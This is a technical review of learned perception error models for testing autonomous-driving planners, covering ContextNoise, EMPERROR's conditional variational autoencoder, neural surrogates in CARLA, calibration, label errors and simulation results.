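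ContextNoise is trained to predict PnPNet's boxes from the human annotations. Wong and colleagues trained PnPNet on one half of the nuScenes training scenes and ContextNoise on the other half.

They counted how many of PnPNet's car boxes a simulated list could match at an IoU of at least 0.5, which bears directly on false positives. The true boxes alone matched 72.0%. The remaining 28% were far from any true car or badly misplaced, and many may have had low scores because the team set PnPNet's confidence threshold to zero. A per-object network that moves and drops true boxes matched only 72.1%. ContextNoise matched 80.3%. It reproduced some of the boxes that per-object models miss, though better placement of boxes for real cars may account for part of the gain.

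Wong and colleagues also show a case where PnPNet reported partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle, and ContextNoise did the same. To test which inputs matter, they trained versions of ContextNoise with fewer input images. Adding the occlusion images to the object images barely changed average precision for pedestrians (64.0% and 63.8%, measured against PnPNet's boxes), while adding the map raised it to 68.6%. Perhaps the network could already infer most of the occlusion from the objects' positions, whereas the map contained new information.

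Ju, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Imitation*, kept the general design but used only the current frame. They added an image that encodes how far ahead each pixel is, since detectors do worse at a distance and a convolutional network otherwise has no direct measure of it. They also added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. This term, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two collections of numbers X and Y as a whole:

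MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k measures the similarity of two numbers and falls from 1 when they are equal towards 0 as they move apart. If X and Y have the same distribution, the three averages cancel. Ju and colleagues apply the term to the boxes of the imitator and the detector, and again to their errors relative to the annotations. The term would therefore still penalize an imitator whose boxes are all close to the detector's but whose errors are too uniform. In one of their example scenes, the imitator produces a false positive similar to the target detector's.

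Both studies imitated lidar systems, which measure distance directly, so they do not show how well this design would reproduce the long lines of duplicates typical of cameras.

### Why a fixed output is a limitation

Neither network uses random numbers once it is trained, so each returns the same list every time it is run on the same scene. The real detector's lists vary even between scenes with the same geometry. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their scene description is simple and that the factors affecting perception are extremely complex. They also mention that detectors trained repeatedly with similar settings behave slightly differently. Those differences matter less when the model imitates one particular trained detector, but the inputs missing from the scene description are reason enough to want more than one possible output per scene.

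An error model that gives a single output for each scene can also make errors that the detector never makes. Suppose a car is 40 m away, and the detector reports it at 38 m in half of similar scenes and at 44 m in the other half. A network that minimises squared error will report 41 m, a distance the detector never gave. A network with separate cells at 38 m and 44 m could learn a score of 0.5 for each. But if a tester used these scores as probabilities and drew each box independently, a quarter of the lists would contain both boxes and a quarter would contain neither. To get exactly one box every time, the two draws have to depend on each other.

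Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015) demonstrated the same problem with images of handwritten digits in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*. They gave a network one quarter of each image and had it predict the rest. An ordinary network returned a single blurred completion. Their alternative, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), has an additional random input and returned a range of sharper completions, sometimes of different digits, such as a 3 in one sample and a 5 in another. It also gave the true completions a higher probability. Its advantage per pixel was more than twice as large when given one quarter of the image as when given three quarters, which left less to guess.

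### Queries for real and false objects

Hanselmann and colleagues use a CVAE for their error model, EMPERROR, and fit it to the camera detectors DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. EMPERROR takes the true objects in one frame, a map and a random input, and outputs a list of proxy detections that varies with the random input.

The model works on a set of queries, each a row of 256 numbers that represents one possible box. For each true object, a small neural network converts the object's position, heading, size, class and motion into a query. This is a good starting point because most true objects have a matching detection, so the model only has to learn how the detector's box differs from the true one. Another 128 queries are for false positives. Their starting values are learned from the whole dataset and are the same in every scene. Without these queries, the model imitated DETR3D distinctly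 less well.

The queries then exchange information through attention, the central operation of a neural network called a transformer. In simplified form, attention updates each query qᵢ by adding a weighted average:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is information computed from query j, and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The network calculates the weights from the queries, so they differ from scene to scene. For example, a false-positive query may put most of its weight on an oncoming car and become a duplicate detection a few metres behind it. The query for a hidden pedestrian may put its weight on the van in front. The order in which the objects are listed makes no difference.

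This exchange among the queries is self-attention. In cross-attention, the vⱼ come from another source, here the cells of the map, so the errors can depend on whether an object is on the road or in a car park. A transformer repeats both operations in several layers.

The object data do not include the visibility level that simpler models use, so the network has to infer occlusion from the objects' positions. Anything that hides a car but isn't on the object list, such as a hedge, is probably missing from the input. Street furniture is also missing, so if the detector tends to mistake litter bins for pedestrians, the model can learn to place false pedestrians at about the right rate and beside the right kind of road, but not at a particular bin.

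### A random vector for every query

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses internally and that does not appear in the data. In EMPERROR, each query n has a latent vector zₙ of 32 numbers, which determines the error pattern for that query. Two networks turn a scene into proxy detections:

1. The prior encoder applies attention to the queries and the map. From the change this makes to each query, it computes 32 means μₙ and 32 standard deviations σₙ. The model then draws zₙ = μₙ + σₙ · ε, where ε is a vector of 32 independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian.
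2. The decoder combines each original query with its zₙ, applies attention again, and returns a box and a score between 0 and 1 for each class. It is deterministic, so the same latent vectors always give the same list.

The final list leaves out boxes whose highest score is below 0.2. An object is therefore missed when its query scores below 0.2, and a query that belongs to no true object produces a false positive when it scores at least 0.2.

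The model can produce related errors across a scene even though it draws each latent vector independently. The means and standard deviations come from the whole scene, and the decoder's attention lets every box depend on every latent vector. For instance, the decoder could use a number in one parked car's vector to set the heading error of the entire row.

### What training tries to maximise

The training data consist of scenes together with the list that the real detector returned for each. Let S be the true objects (W in Piazzoni's notation), M the map, B̂ the detector's list and Z all the latent vectors together. The probability that the model gives to the detector's list is

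P(B̂ | S, M) = ∫ P(B̂ | S, M, Z) P(Z | S, M) dZ

The integral averages the probability of the detector's list over every possible error pattern Z, weighting each pattern by its own probability. Suppose there were only two patterns. Pattern A has probability 0.7 and would produce the observed list with probability 0.1. Pattern B has probability 0.3 and would produce it with probability 0.6. The overall probability of the observed list is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

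In the real model, Z has thousands of dimensions. For example, a scene with 20 objects has 148 queries and 4,736 latent numbers. The integral cannot be calculated, and random draws of Z would almost never give a list close to the detector's.

Training therefore uses a third network, the posterior encoder. It resembles the prior encoder but also receives the detector's list through another cross-attention step. From the list it estimates which error patterns could have produced it. Call its distribution q(Z) and that of the prior encoder p(Z). Training can then work with the evidence lower bound, which is never larger than the log-probability of the data:

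log P(B̂ | S, M) ≥ E_q[log P(B̂ | S, M, Z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

E_q is the average over patterns drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(Z) log [q(Z) / p(Z)] dZ

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Sohn and colleagues show that the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by another KL divergence, between q and the exact distribution of Z given the detector's list. Because this divergence cannot be negative, the right side is a lower bound, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out.

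We can check this with the two-pattern example. Given the observed list, the exact probabilities of A and B are 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28 and 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. If q has these values, the bound is log 0.25 = −1.39. If q is 0.5 for each pattern, the bound drops to −1.49.

The first term of the bound rewards the model for reproducing the detector's list from Z. With this term alone, the posterior encoder could encode the whole list in Z. The decoder would then reproduce the list perfectly in training, but the prior encoder could not supply a suitable code for a new scene, where there is no detector output. The second term prevents this by penalising codes to which the prior encoder assigns low probability.

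### Matching and the reconstruction loss

The decoder returns exactly one list for each Z, so the first term measures how far this list is from the detector's. A detection that the greedy matching pairs with a true object stays assigned to that object's query throughout training. The Hungarian algorithm reassigns the leftover detections as the model changes, and it can assign one to the query of an object that the detector missed.

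Let Ω be the set of matched pairs and U the set of proxy boxes left over. The reconstruction loss is

L_recon = Σ_(i,j)∈Ω [ ‖b̃ᵢ − b̂ⱼ‖₁ + Σ_c BCE(s̃ᵢc, ŝⱼc) ] − Σ_i∈U Σ_c log(1 − s̃ᵢc)

The first part adds up the absolute differences in position, size, heading and velocity between the proxy box b̃ᵢ and the detector's box b̂ⱼ. The second compares their scores s̃ and ŝ for each class c by binary cross-entropy:

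BCE(s̃, ŝ) = −ŝ log s̃ − (1 − ŝ) log(1 − s̃)

This term is smallest when the model's score equals the detector's. If the detector gave a duplicate a score of 0.3, the model should also give it 0.3, rather than 0 because the object is false or 1 because the box was on the list. The last part of the loss lowers the scores of boxes that match nothing. An unmatched box with a score of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3.

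Hanselmann and colleagues collected the detections from a part of the nuScenes training set that they had not used to train the detectors.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The posterior encoder receives the detector's output during training, but the prior encoder does not receive it when the model is used. Sohn and colleagues noted this gap in their original CVAE and tried to close it by giving the KL term more weight, but found this ineffective.

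The KL divergence also penalizes the two possible mismatches unequally. KL(q ‖ p) becomes very large if the posterior assigns a pattern high probability and the prior assigns it almost none, but increases little if the prior assigns probability to patterns that are very unlikely under the posterior. The prior encoder can therefore lower its loss by producing a distribution that is too wide. When a tester later draws from it, some of the latent vectors will be unlike any the decoder received in training, and the resulting lists may be nonsense. Hanselmann and colleagues found that, with the KL divergence, the average variance of the latent numbers was about the same but the largest variances could become very large.

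They replaced it with a measure studied by Deasy, Simidjievski and Liò (2020), in *Constraining Variational Inference with Geometric Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This measure compares both distributions with an intermediate one, g. With equal weights, it is

JS^G(q ‖ p) = ½ KL(q ‖ g) + ½ KL(p ‖ g), with g proportional to √(q · p)

A parameter α shifts the measure from KL(q ‖ p) at one extreme to KL(p ‖ q) at the other, and EMPERROR uses the midpoint, α = 0.5. In the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, g is the plain average of the two distributions, and the divergence has no exact formula when q and p are Gaussian. If g is their geometric mean instead, it is also Gaussian, and the divergence has a simple formula.

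The table shows the penalty for a single latent number if q is a standard Gaussian and p has the same mean but the wrong width.

| Prior p | KL(q ‖ p) | JS^G with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times too wide | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Three times too narrow | 2.90 | 0.63 |

The KL divergence penalises a prior that is too narrow more than four times as heavily as one that is too wide, whereas the replacement penalises both equally. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces diversity. Several error patterns are usually possible for a scene, and a narrower prior may exclude some rare ones that the real detector does produce. That is a loss for a tester looking for rare failures, but a crash caused by an impossible object list would be of no use either.

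The training loss is L_recon + β · JS^G, with β = 0.01 after the first three passes through the data. Because of the small β and the new divergence, the loss is no longer a true lower bound on the probability of the data.

### One scene, two object lists

Suppose a van is parked 12 m ahead with a pedestrian half hidden behind it. Another car is approaching from 40 m away, and three cars are parked side by side at right angles to the road. The scene has six true objects, so the model creates 134 queries and draws 4,288 latent numbers. The table gives two possible results, with invented values.

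| Query | True scene | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 12 m | 12.2 m, score 0.81 | 11.9 m, score 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 14 m | 14.3 m, score 0.41 | Score 0.12, left out |
| Oncoming car | 40 m, 10 m/s | 38.8 m, 9 m/s, score 0.66 | 41.1 m, 10 m/s, score 0.70 |
| Three parked cars | Headings 90°, 90°, 90° | 84°, 85°, 84° | 93°, 92°, 93° |
| One false-positive query | No object | Car at 44 m, score 0.29 | Score 0.05, left out |
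| Other 127 false-positive queries | No object | Scores below 0.2, left out | Scores below 0.2, left out |

The prior encoder runs once for this scene, so both samples share the same means and standard deviations and differ only in the random numbers ε. In the first sample, the planner receives a duplicate of the oncoming car along the same line of sight, and all the parked cars are rotated by about 6° in the same direction. The second sample contains neither the duplicate nor the pedestrian. A tester can draw more lists as needed, or search the latent vectors for a list that leads the planner into a collision.

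### From one frame to the next

EMPERROR treats each frame separately, without receiving its previous output or latent vectors. On the project's website, Hanselmann and colleagues state that the error patterns remain consistent over a sequence and closely match the detector's, even though the model samples each time step independently. They support this with visualisations rather than measurements of how long errors last.

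The model's output should be somewhat consistent from frame to frame, because a scene changes little in half a second and the prior encoder therefore gives nearly the same means. But like the per-object networks, the model cannot reproduce errors that persist because of something missing from its input, such as the colour of a person's coat.

Two of the three target detectors also use information from earlier frames. StreamPETR carries over candidate boxes, and BEVFormer reuses a grid of features. A false object may persist in their output because it was there a moment before, and EMPERROR has no input that could represent this. The convolutional imitators have the opposite problem, because they always give the same output for the same scene and so repeat an error until the scene changes.

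The missing memory does not affect the planner tests of Hanselmann and colleagues, which use single frames. In a closed-loop test, a missed pedestrian would too often reappear in the next frame, in time for the planner to brake. One possible remedy is to carry over part of each object's random numbers:

ε_t = ρ · ε_(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²) · η_t

Here η_t is a new random draw and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the frames are independent, and at ρ = 1 each object keeps the same random numbers for the whole drive. The distribution within any single frame is the same for every ρ, so one would have to fit ρ to consecutive frames of the detector's output.

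## How closely do error models match the detectors they imitate?

An error model can match its detector in three ways. It can have the same error statistics, such as the share of pedestrians it misses at each distance. It can make the same errors on the same objects, such as missing the same pedestrian the detector missed. Or it can lead the planner to drive as it would with the detector.

An error model can match a detector's miss rate without missing the same objects. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians, and all 20 are half hidden behind parked cars. A model that drops 20 pedestrians at random has the right miss rate, but on average only four of its misses coincide with the detector's. In simulation, it will usually keep a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, so the planner will brake where the real vehicle would not.

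Checking whether a model makes the same errors as the detector on the same objects can also underrate a random model. Suppose the detector finds 70% of the cars at a certain distance, and which ones it finds depends on paintwork and light, which are not among the model's inputs. A model that reports each car with a probability of 70% agrees with the detector 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that reports every car agrees 70% of the time, so it scores better even though it reproduces none of the detector's misses.

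Piazzoni and colleagues argue that an error model is valid only if the vehicle drives much as it would with the actual sensors and perception software. In a simulator, one can check this by running the same drive twice, once with the detector working on simulated sensor data and once with the error model. For a model fitted to real recordings, the reference would have to be a real vehicle on a test track, and any difference in driving could also come from the simulator's vehicle dynamics. They therefore suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors instead, which they call more straightforward but arguably less effective.

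### Driving in a simulator

Sadeghi and colleagues ran the direct comparison in CARLA. In their first task, the vehicle follows a fast car that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car ahead. They compared the target detector, a lidar network called PIXOR, with their neural surrogate, a logistic regression that predicts only misses, the Gaussian Fuzzer (which shifts objects but never drops one), and the true object list.

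| Source of the object list | Strongest braking (share of maximum) | Time of strongest braking | Average distance from the PIXOR run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 100% | 13.5 s | – |
| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Logistic regression | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Gaussian Fuzzer | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| Ground truth | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

With the true list of objects, the vehicle slows gently and hardly brakes. With PIXOR, missed detections delay the response until the vehicle has to brake fully, and the neural surrogate reproduces this delay to within 0.1 s. The Gaussian Fuzzer's position errors are about right, with a mean squared error of 0.295 on the test recordings against PIXOR's 0.273, but it never misses the parked car, so the vehicle follows nearly the same path as with perfect perception. The logistic regression misses more objects than PIXOR (76% against 52%),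 yet the vehicle brakes only half as hard as it does with PIXOR, presumably because too few of those misses affect the parked car at the critical moment.

The second experiment used the CARLA leaderboard, a set of long urban and motorway routes, and covered about a hundred times as much driving as the first. The detector was CenterPoint, another lidar network, and the planner followed a fixed path and braked for obstacles.

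| | CenterPoint | Neural surrogate | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average route completion | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The surrogate comes much closer to the detector than the true list does. A test with perfect perception would have missed more than half of the collisions. But the vehicle got further along its routes with the surrogate than with the detector. CenterPoint sometimes reports street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupts the planner, whereas the surrogate produces no false positives. Dividing the collisions by the completion rate gives about 73 per full set of routes for the detector and 67 for the surrogate. On this rough measure, as on the median time between collisions, the surrogate makes the planner look somewhat safer than it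 is with the detector, although the surrogate's raw count is higher. The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. If the collisions were independent, 60 for the detector and 63 for the surrogate would be compatible with a true surrogate-to-detector ratio from about 0.7 to 1.5.

Ju and colleagues tested in CARLA whether an imitator is good enough to train a planner with. They trained planners by reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error from rewards, and tested all of them on the real detector's output. The reward amounts to the distance driven before a collision.

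| Target detector | Trained on perfect lists | Trained on imitated detections | Trained on real detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 209 | 237 | 267 |
| PV-RCNN | 212 | 247 | 290 |
| CenterPoint | 217 | 271 | 273 |

Training planners on imitated detections gave 96% of the possible gain for CenterPoint but only 48% for PointPillars and 44% for PV-RCNN. The difference between detectors may be partly due to chance, because reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs and Ju and colleagues tested the best version of each planner. Training with a poor imitation can be worse than training with none. Planners trained with Ju and colleagues' implementation of ContextNoise, an earlier imitator, earned rewards of only 104 to 124.

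All these drives used simulated sensor data, and agreement there may not carry over to the road. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared paired real and synthetic scenes for three perception systems. Similarity between the outputs or between the images was at best weakly related to whether a system relied on the same evidence in both scenes. For example, a detector might miss a parked car in CARLA because of how the simulator models reflections, and miss one on the road for a different reason.

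### Comparing plans on recorded drives

Recorded drives provide real sensor data, which a simulator does not, without requiring a test vehicle on a track. For each frame, one can give the planner the real detector's list of detected objects, then the error model's list, and compare the two plans. This comparison covers only one planning step at a time.

Wong and colleagues did this on ATG4D, a collection of 6,500 drives from North American cities, with a learned planner called PLT. They also counted the scenarios in which the plan led to a collision. The last two columns of the table follow from their published recall and overlap figures.

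| Object list | Distance from the real system's plan after 3 s | Real collisions reproduced, per 100 | Additional collisions, per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.5 cm | 58 | 10 |
| Fixed Gaussian noise | 15.9 cm | 93 | 169 |
| Per-object network | 7.0 cm | 64 | 10 |
| ContextNoise | 5.6 cm | 74 | 14 |

Gaussian noise reproduces nearly all the collisions that happen with the real system, but only because it causes so many. Nearly two thirds of the collisions it causes do not happen with the real system. Noise that ignores the scene can also make plans less realistic than no noise at all. Plans made with Gaussian noise are further from the real ones than plans made with a perfect list of objects, and plans made with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the system's actual errors are further still, at 18.0 cm.

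ContextNoise, which uses the whole scene, reduced the distance between plans by 41% compared with a perfect list. For a simple car-following planner, the reduction was 30%, from 25.2 to 17.6 cm. Even so, an engineer who relied on ContextNoise would miss about a quarter of the scenarios in which the real system's errors lead PLT into a collision. The collision figures for the car-following planner with a perfect list contain a mistake, because the overlap (52.9%) cannot exceed the recall (32.4%).

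Wong and colleagues also measured how much the model's inputs affect the planner. On the validation drives, adding occlusion images left the distance between PLT's plans at 4.7 cm, and adding the map as well reduced it to 4.2 cm. For the car-following planner, the distance was 15.0 cm with neither input, 14.4 cm with occlusion images and 14.2 cm with both.

Comparing boxes individually ranked the models in the same order as comparing plans, except that the fitted mixture did slightly better than the fixed Gaussian. When Wong and colleagues scored the models against the real system's car boxes on nuScenes, average precision was 72.2% for ContextNoise, 65.7% for the per-object network, 51.5% for the perfect list and 4.9% for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise scores badly partly because it drops different cars from the ones the real system misses, as any model with independent random misses would.

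Error models imitate detectors noticeably less well on real data than in a simulator. The average precision of Ju and colleagues' imitator was 89–94% for its three detectors in CARLA but 55–65% on nuScenes. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* presents MIDAR, a lidar substitute that predicts which vehicles CenterPoint will miss. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen missed vehicle as more likely to be missed than a randomly chosen detected one, was 94% in CARLA and 86% on nuScenes. A network that considers each vehicle separately reached 86% in CARLA and 83% on nuScenes, so using the surrounding vehicles added 8 percentage points in CARLA but only 3 on real data.

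The MIDAR paper also shows that an error model can match a detector's miss rates and still make a task look easier than it is. The task was to reconstruct the paths of all the traffic on a simulated motorway from the detections of a few automated vehicles. When vehicles were dropped at random, using CenterPoint's miss rate for each 10 m band of distance, the average position error was 10% smaller than with CenterPoint's real detections. With MIDAR, the error was nearly the same as with the real detections. Random misses are usually brief, whereas a lorry can hide the same car for as long as it stays in the way.

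### EMPERROR and its simpler rivals

Hanselmann and colleagues compared EMPERROR, their transformer-based error model, with simpler models on the nuScenes validation scenes. Their measure, the cumulative absolute difference area, compares the model with the detector at every level of recall, from the most confident boxes alone to all of them. For any metric m, such as precision or average position error, the measure is the area between the detector's curve and the model's:

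CD = ∫ |m_detector(r) − m_model(r)| dr

where r is the recall. Suppose a detector has a precision of 0.9 over the lower half of the recall range and 0.5 over the upper half, and the model has 0.7 throughout. Their averages are equal, but the CD is 0.2, because the model's confident boxes are wrong too often and its uncertain ones too rarely.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the best result among the simpler models for that detector and metric, and the second is EMPERROR's. Lower numbers are better.

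| Target detector | Precision | Position | Heading | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.052 / 0.038 | 0.116 / 0.053 | 0.059 / 0.060 | 0.204 / 0.133 |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 / 0.046 | 0.142 / 0.069 | 0.061 / 0.069 | 0.145 / 0.044 |
| StreamPETR | 0.066 / 0.056 | 0.122 / 0.109 | 0.088 / 0.087 | 0.089 / 0.046 |

EMPERROR reduces the mismatch in precision by 26% for DETR3D, 32% for BEVFormer and 15% for StreamPETR, and the mismatch in velocity by more. On heading, however, it only matches a simple per-object network for DETR3D and does worse than another for BEVFormer, although Hanselmann and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across all metrics. The heading result is a little surprising, because the shared heading errors of parked cars were one reason for modelling the whole scene.

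In an ablation without its queries for false positives, EMPERROR's mismatch with DETR3D rose to 0.051 in precision and 0.115 in position, practically the same as the best simple models. Most of its advantage on these two metrics therefore seems to come from its ability to add boxes. Without these queries, its velocity mismatch was still lower than the best simple model's, at 0.182 against 0.204. Doubling the number of false-positive queries to 256 made little difference. Training with the ordinary KL divergence gave a precision mismatch of 0.044 instead of 0.038.

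Giving the simple models more information did not always bring them closer to the detector. Adding the map to a per-object network with Gaussian errors raised its precision mismatch from 0.061 to 0.065. Removing the visibility level lowered the precision mismatch to 0.057 but raised the velocity mismatch from 0.204 to 0.310. Differences of a few thousandths may just be variation between training runs.

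The CD measures only error statistics. Both curves come from comparisons with the ground truth, so a model could score a perfect zero while missing different cars from those the detector misses. Hanselmann and colleagues rely on pictures of example scenes to show the errors on particular objects, and they assess the planner's behaviour by comparing its results on real and proxy detections.

| Target detector | Collision rate, real detections | Collision rate, proxy detections | Average path error, real / proxy |
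|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 1.23 / 1.22 m |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 1.25 / 1.24 m |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 1.27 / 1.25 m |

The collision rates are close, with the proxy's about 5% higher each time. However, the comparison doesn't include perfect object lists or the simpler error models, so it's unclear whether a worse imitation would have produced different rates. Path error is measured from the human driver's path, so different plans can have the same error. Equal collision rates could also come from collisions in different scenes, so Wong and colleagues' count of shared collisions is more informative.

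Averaging over all frames may also overstate how closely an error model matches its detector, because most detection errors have no effect on the plan. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, switching a detector from small to large images changed a braking controller's score in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames, or 8%. If a similar share applies to EMPERROR's planner, more than nine tenths of the frames in the comparison provide little evidence of that match.

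The proxy detections in this test came from the mean of each latent distribution, which gives one typical list per scene. The test therefore does not show whether random draws vary as much as the real detector's output.

### How much time an error model saves

In Sadeghi and colleagues' braking task, one simulation step took 1.644 s with PIXOR and 0.087 s with the neural surrogate, which made the step about 19 times faster. PIXOR itself accounted for 1.511 s and the surrogate for 0.017 s. But both ran on a laptop processor, while detectors normally run on graphics cards. The MIDAR paper reports that CenterPoint took 18–19 ms per vehicle on an RTX 4090, a fast graphics card. If PIXOR had been that fast, a step would have taken about 0.15 s, and the surrogate would have shortened it by less than half.

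MIDAR itself took about 7 ms per vehicle, and a complete simulation step was between 2.6 and 2.8 times as fast as one with CARLA's lidar and CenterPoint. MIDAR also used less than 0.5 GB of memory on the graphics card, compared with 21 GB for the lidar and CenterPoint, so an engineer could run many more simulations at once on the same hardware.

### Calibration

An error model is calibrated if its probabilities match the detector's actual error frequencies. For example, the detector should miss about 20% of the objects to which the model assigns a 20% chance of being missed. Small calibration errors compound over time. If the model assigns a 2% chance of a miss when the true chance is 1%, and misses are independent, it will produce five misses in a row 2⁵ = 32 times too often.

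Most of the measures above do not test calibration. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks objects, so halving all the model's miss probabilities would not change the AUC. Sadeghi and colleagues list calibration as future work.

Some training methods even work against it. The settings listed for Sadeghi and colleagues' leaderboard surrogate, and for MIDAR, include the focal loss:

−(1 − p)² log p

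Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The factor (1 − p)² gives more weight to objects that the model predicts poorly, but it also pulls probabilities towards 0.5. For a type of object that the detector finds 90% of the time, with equal class weights, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts about 69%. Sampling from that prediction would miss such objects about three times as often as the detector does. For objects that the detector usually misses, the predicted detection probability is too high instead, so overall recall can look right even if the model misses easy objects too often and hard ones too rarely. The distortion may have been smaller in practice, but checking this would require comparing predicted and observed frequencies.

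EMPERROR is calibrated if an error pattern that appears in 1% of its random draws appears in about 1% of comparable real scenes. Its training may also hurt calibration, since it gives up some diversity for plausibility.

If a planner uses the detector's confidence scores, an error model has to reproduce those scores as well as the boxes, including any overconfidence. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a planning benchmark. The system that passed uncertainty about object classes on to later stages handled complex scenarios better.

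### Unfamiliar conditions and faulty labels

An error model has no information about conditions missing from the data it was fitted to. If engineers fit it to data from dry roads and then simulate snow, it will produce dry-road errors in the snow, and nothing in its output will indicate a problem. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that a model could estimate its own uncertainty to predict where it will go wrong, but they did not try this.

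An error model may stop matching its detector when the detector is moved to another vehicle. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) presents a method for adapting published detectors to other vehicles and tests it on scenes from nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft. In closed-loop drives, a planner called PDM-Closed succeeded more often with the adapted version of each of three detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions. The unadapted detectors were therefore making errors that affected safety, and an error model fitted on the original vehicle could easily fail to reproduce them.

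Ground-truth labels also contain errors. Suppose a street contains 100 cars, of which annotators labelled 80. The detector finds 70 of the labelled cars and 8 of the unlabelled ones. Its real miss rate is 22%, but measured against the labels it misses only 10 of 80 cars, or 12.5%, and the 8 unlabelled cars it found count as false positives. An error model fitted to these data would miss cars too rarely and produce too many false positives.

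*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled four image collections, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI, the collection Innes and Ramamoorthy used to fit their error model, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of the increase comes from small or crowded objects, some of them in regions that KITTI's annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". The missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high and on which the annotators largely agreed amount to 2.4% of the original labels. Another 5.5% of the original labels had badly placed boxes. So the labels are much more reliable for nearby objects, which usually matter most to a planner, than for distant ones. Penquitt and colleagues also found that better labels changed detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. This supports using the original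 labels to rank detectors, but less so to fit error models, which depend on the actual error rates.

A project at Chalmers University of Technology is trying to separate label errors from detector errors. *Collaborative Approach to Sensor Perception Modelling (SENSI)*, by Assadi, Kovaceva and colleagues, distinguishes four sources of error: the sensors and environment, the human labels, the perception model, and gaps in the dataset. The researchers compute the same measures for human labels and for a perception model's output to describe the noise in each. Their error model is meant to predict detection probability and errors in class, position, size and consistency over time, depending on the weather and the object's type and motion. They chose K-Radar, a dataset recorded in varied weather, for the first version.

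The researchers described the two-year project at its halfway point, when early versions of the model were under development. They had already found distinct error patterns for different kinds of weather, road and lighting. For conditions that are rare or absent in the data, they planned to use causal inference, which would estimate the effect of heavy snow, for example, from what is known about its causes and effects elsewhere. They had not yet done this or validated the full model.

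## Which perception errors matter to the planner?

Most detection errors do not change what the vehicle does, but a few determine whether it crashes. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. If it takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 21 m to stop. That leaves 9 m to spare, or about two thirds of a second of travel at that speed. The vehicle therefore stops in time if the detector misses the pedestrian for half a second, but not if the miss lasts one second. The same one-second miss is harmless if the pedestrian is 100 m away.

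The direction of a position error matters as well as its size. The vehicle brakes early if a box is 1 m too near but may stop too late if it is 1 m too far, although the overlap with the true box (IoU) is the same in both cases. A sideways error of 1 m can make a cyclist in the vehicle's lane appear to be outside it.

Many objects are also irrelevant to the planned path, such as a parked car behind the vehicle, though an object's relevance can change within seconds. Planners differ in which errors they tolerate. Piazzoni and colleagues give the example of one planner that handles false positives well but misclassified objects badly, and another that does the opposite. They argue that a better metric could account for timing, position and relevance, but that no metric could suit every planner, so they test the planner itself in simulation.

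### Three sensor sets in simulation

Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo 5.0 in the SVL simulator with each of their three fitted error models: camera only, lidar only, and all sensors together. In the first scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle after 400 m of straight road, timed so that the vehicle hits the pedestrian unless it reacts. In the second, the vehicle catches up with a car travelling at 7 m/s and can follow or overtake it. The third combines the two, and the car ahead may hide the pedestrian.

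They ran every combination 500 times because the error models are random. They considered any approach closer than 1 m as serious as a collision. The table gives the share of runs that came this close.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the camera model, the vehicle almost always failed to avoid the pedestrian, even though the model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. Piazzoni and colleagues traced the failures to large position errors, which kept the planner from recognising that a collision was coming. For example, an angle error of 5° shifts the perceived position of a pedestrian 30 m away by 2.6 m, enough to make someone in the middle of the lane appear to be on the pavement.

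How the model was fitted may have contributed to this result. The fitting used a 10 m matching threshold, so some of the camera's detections would be misses under a stricter rule. The model's position errors also jump from frame to frame, and the planner might respond differently to a camera with steadier errors.

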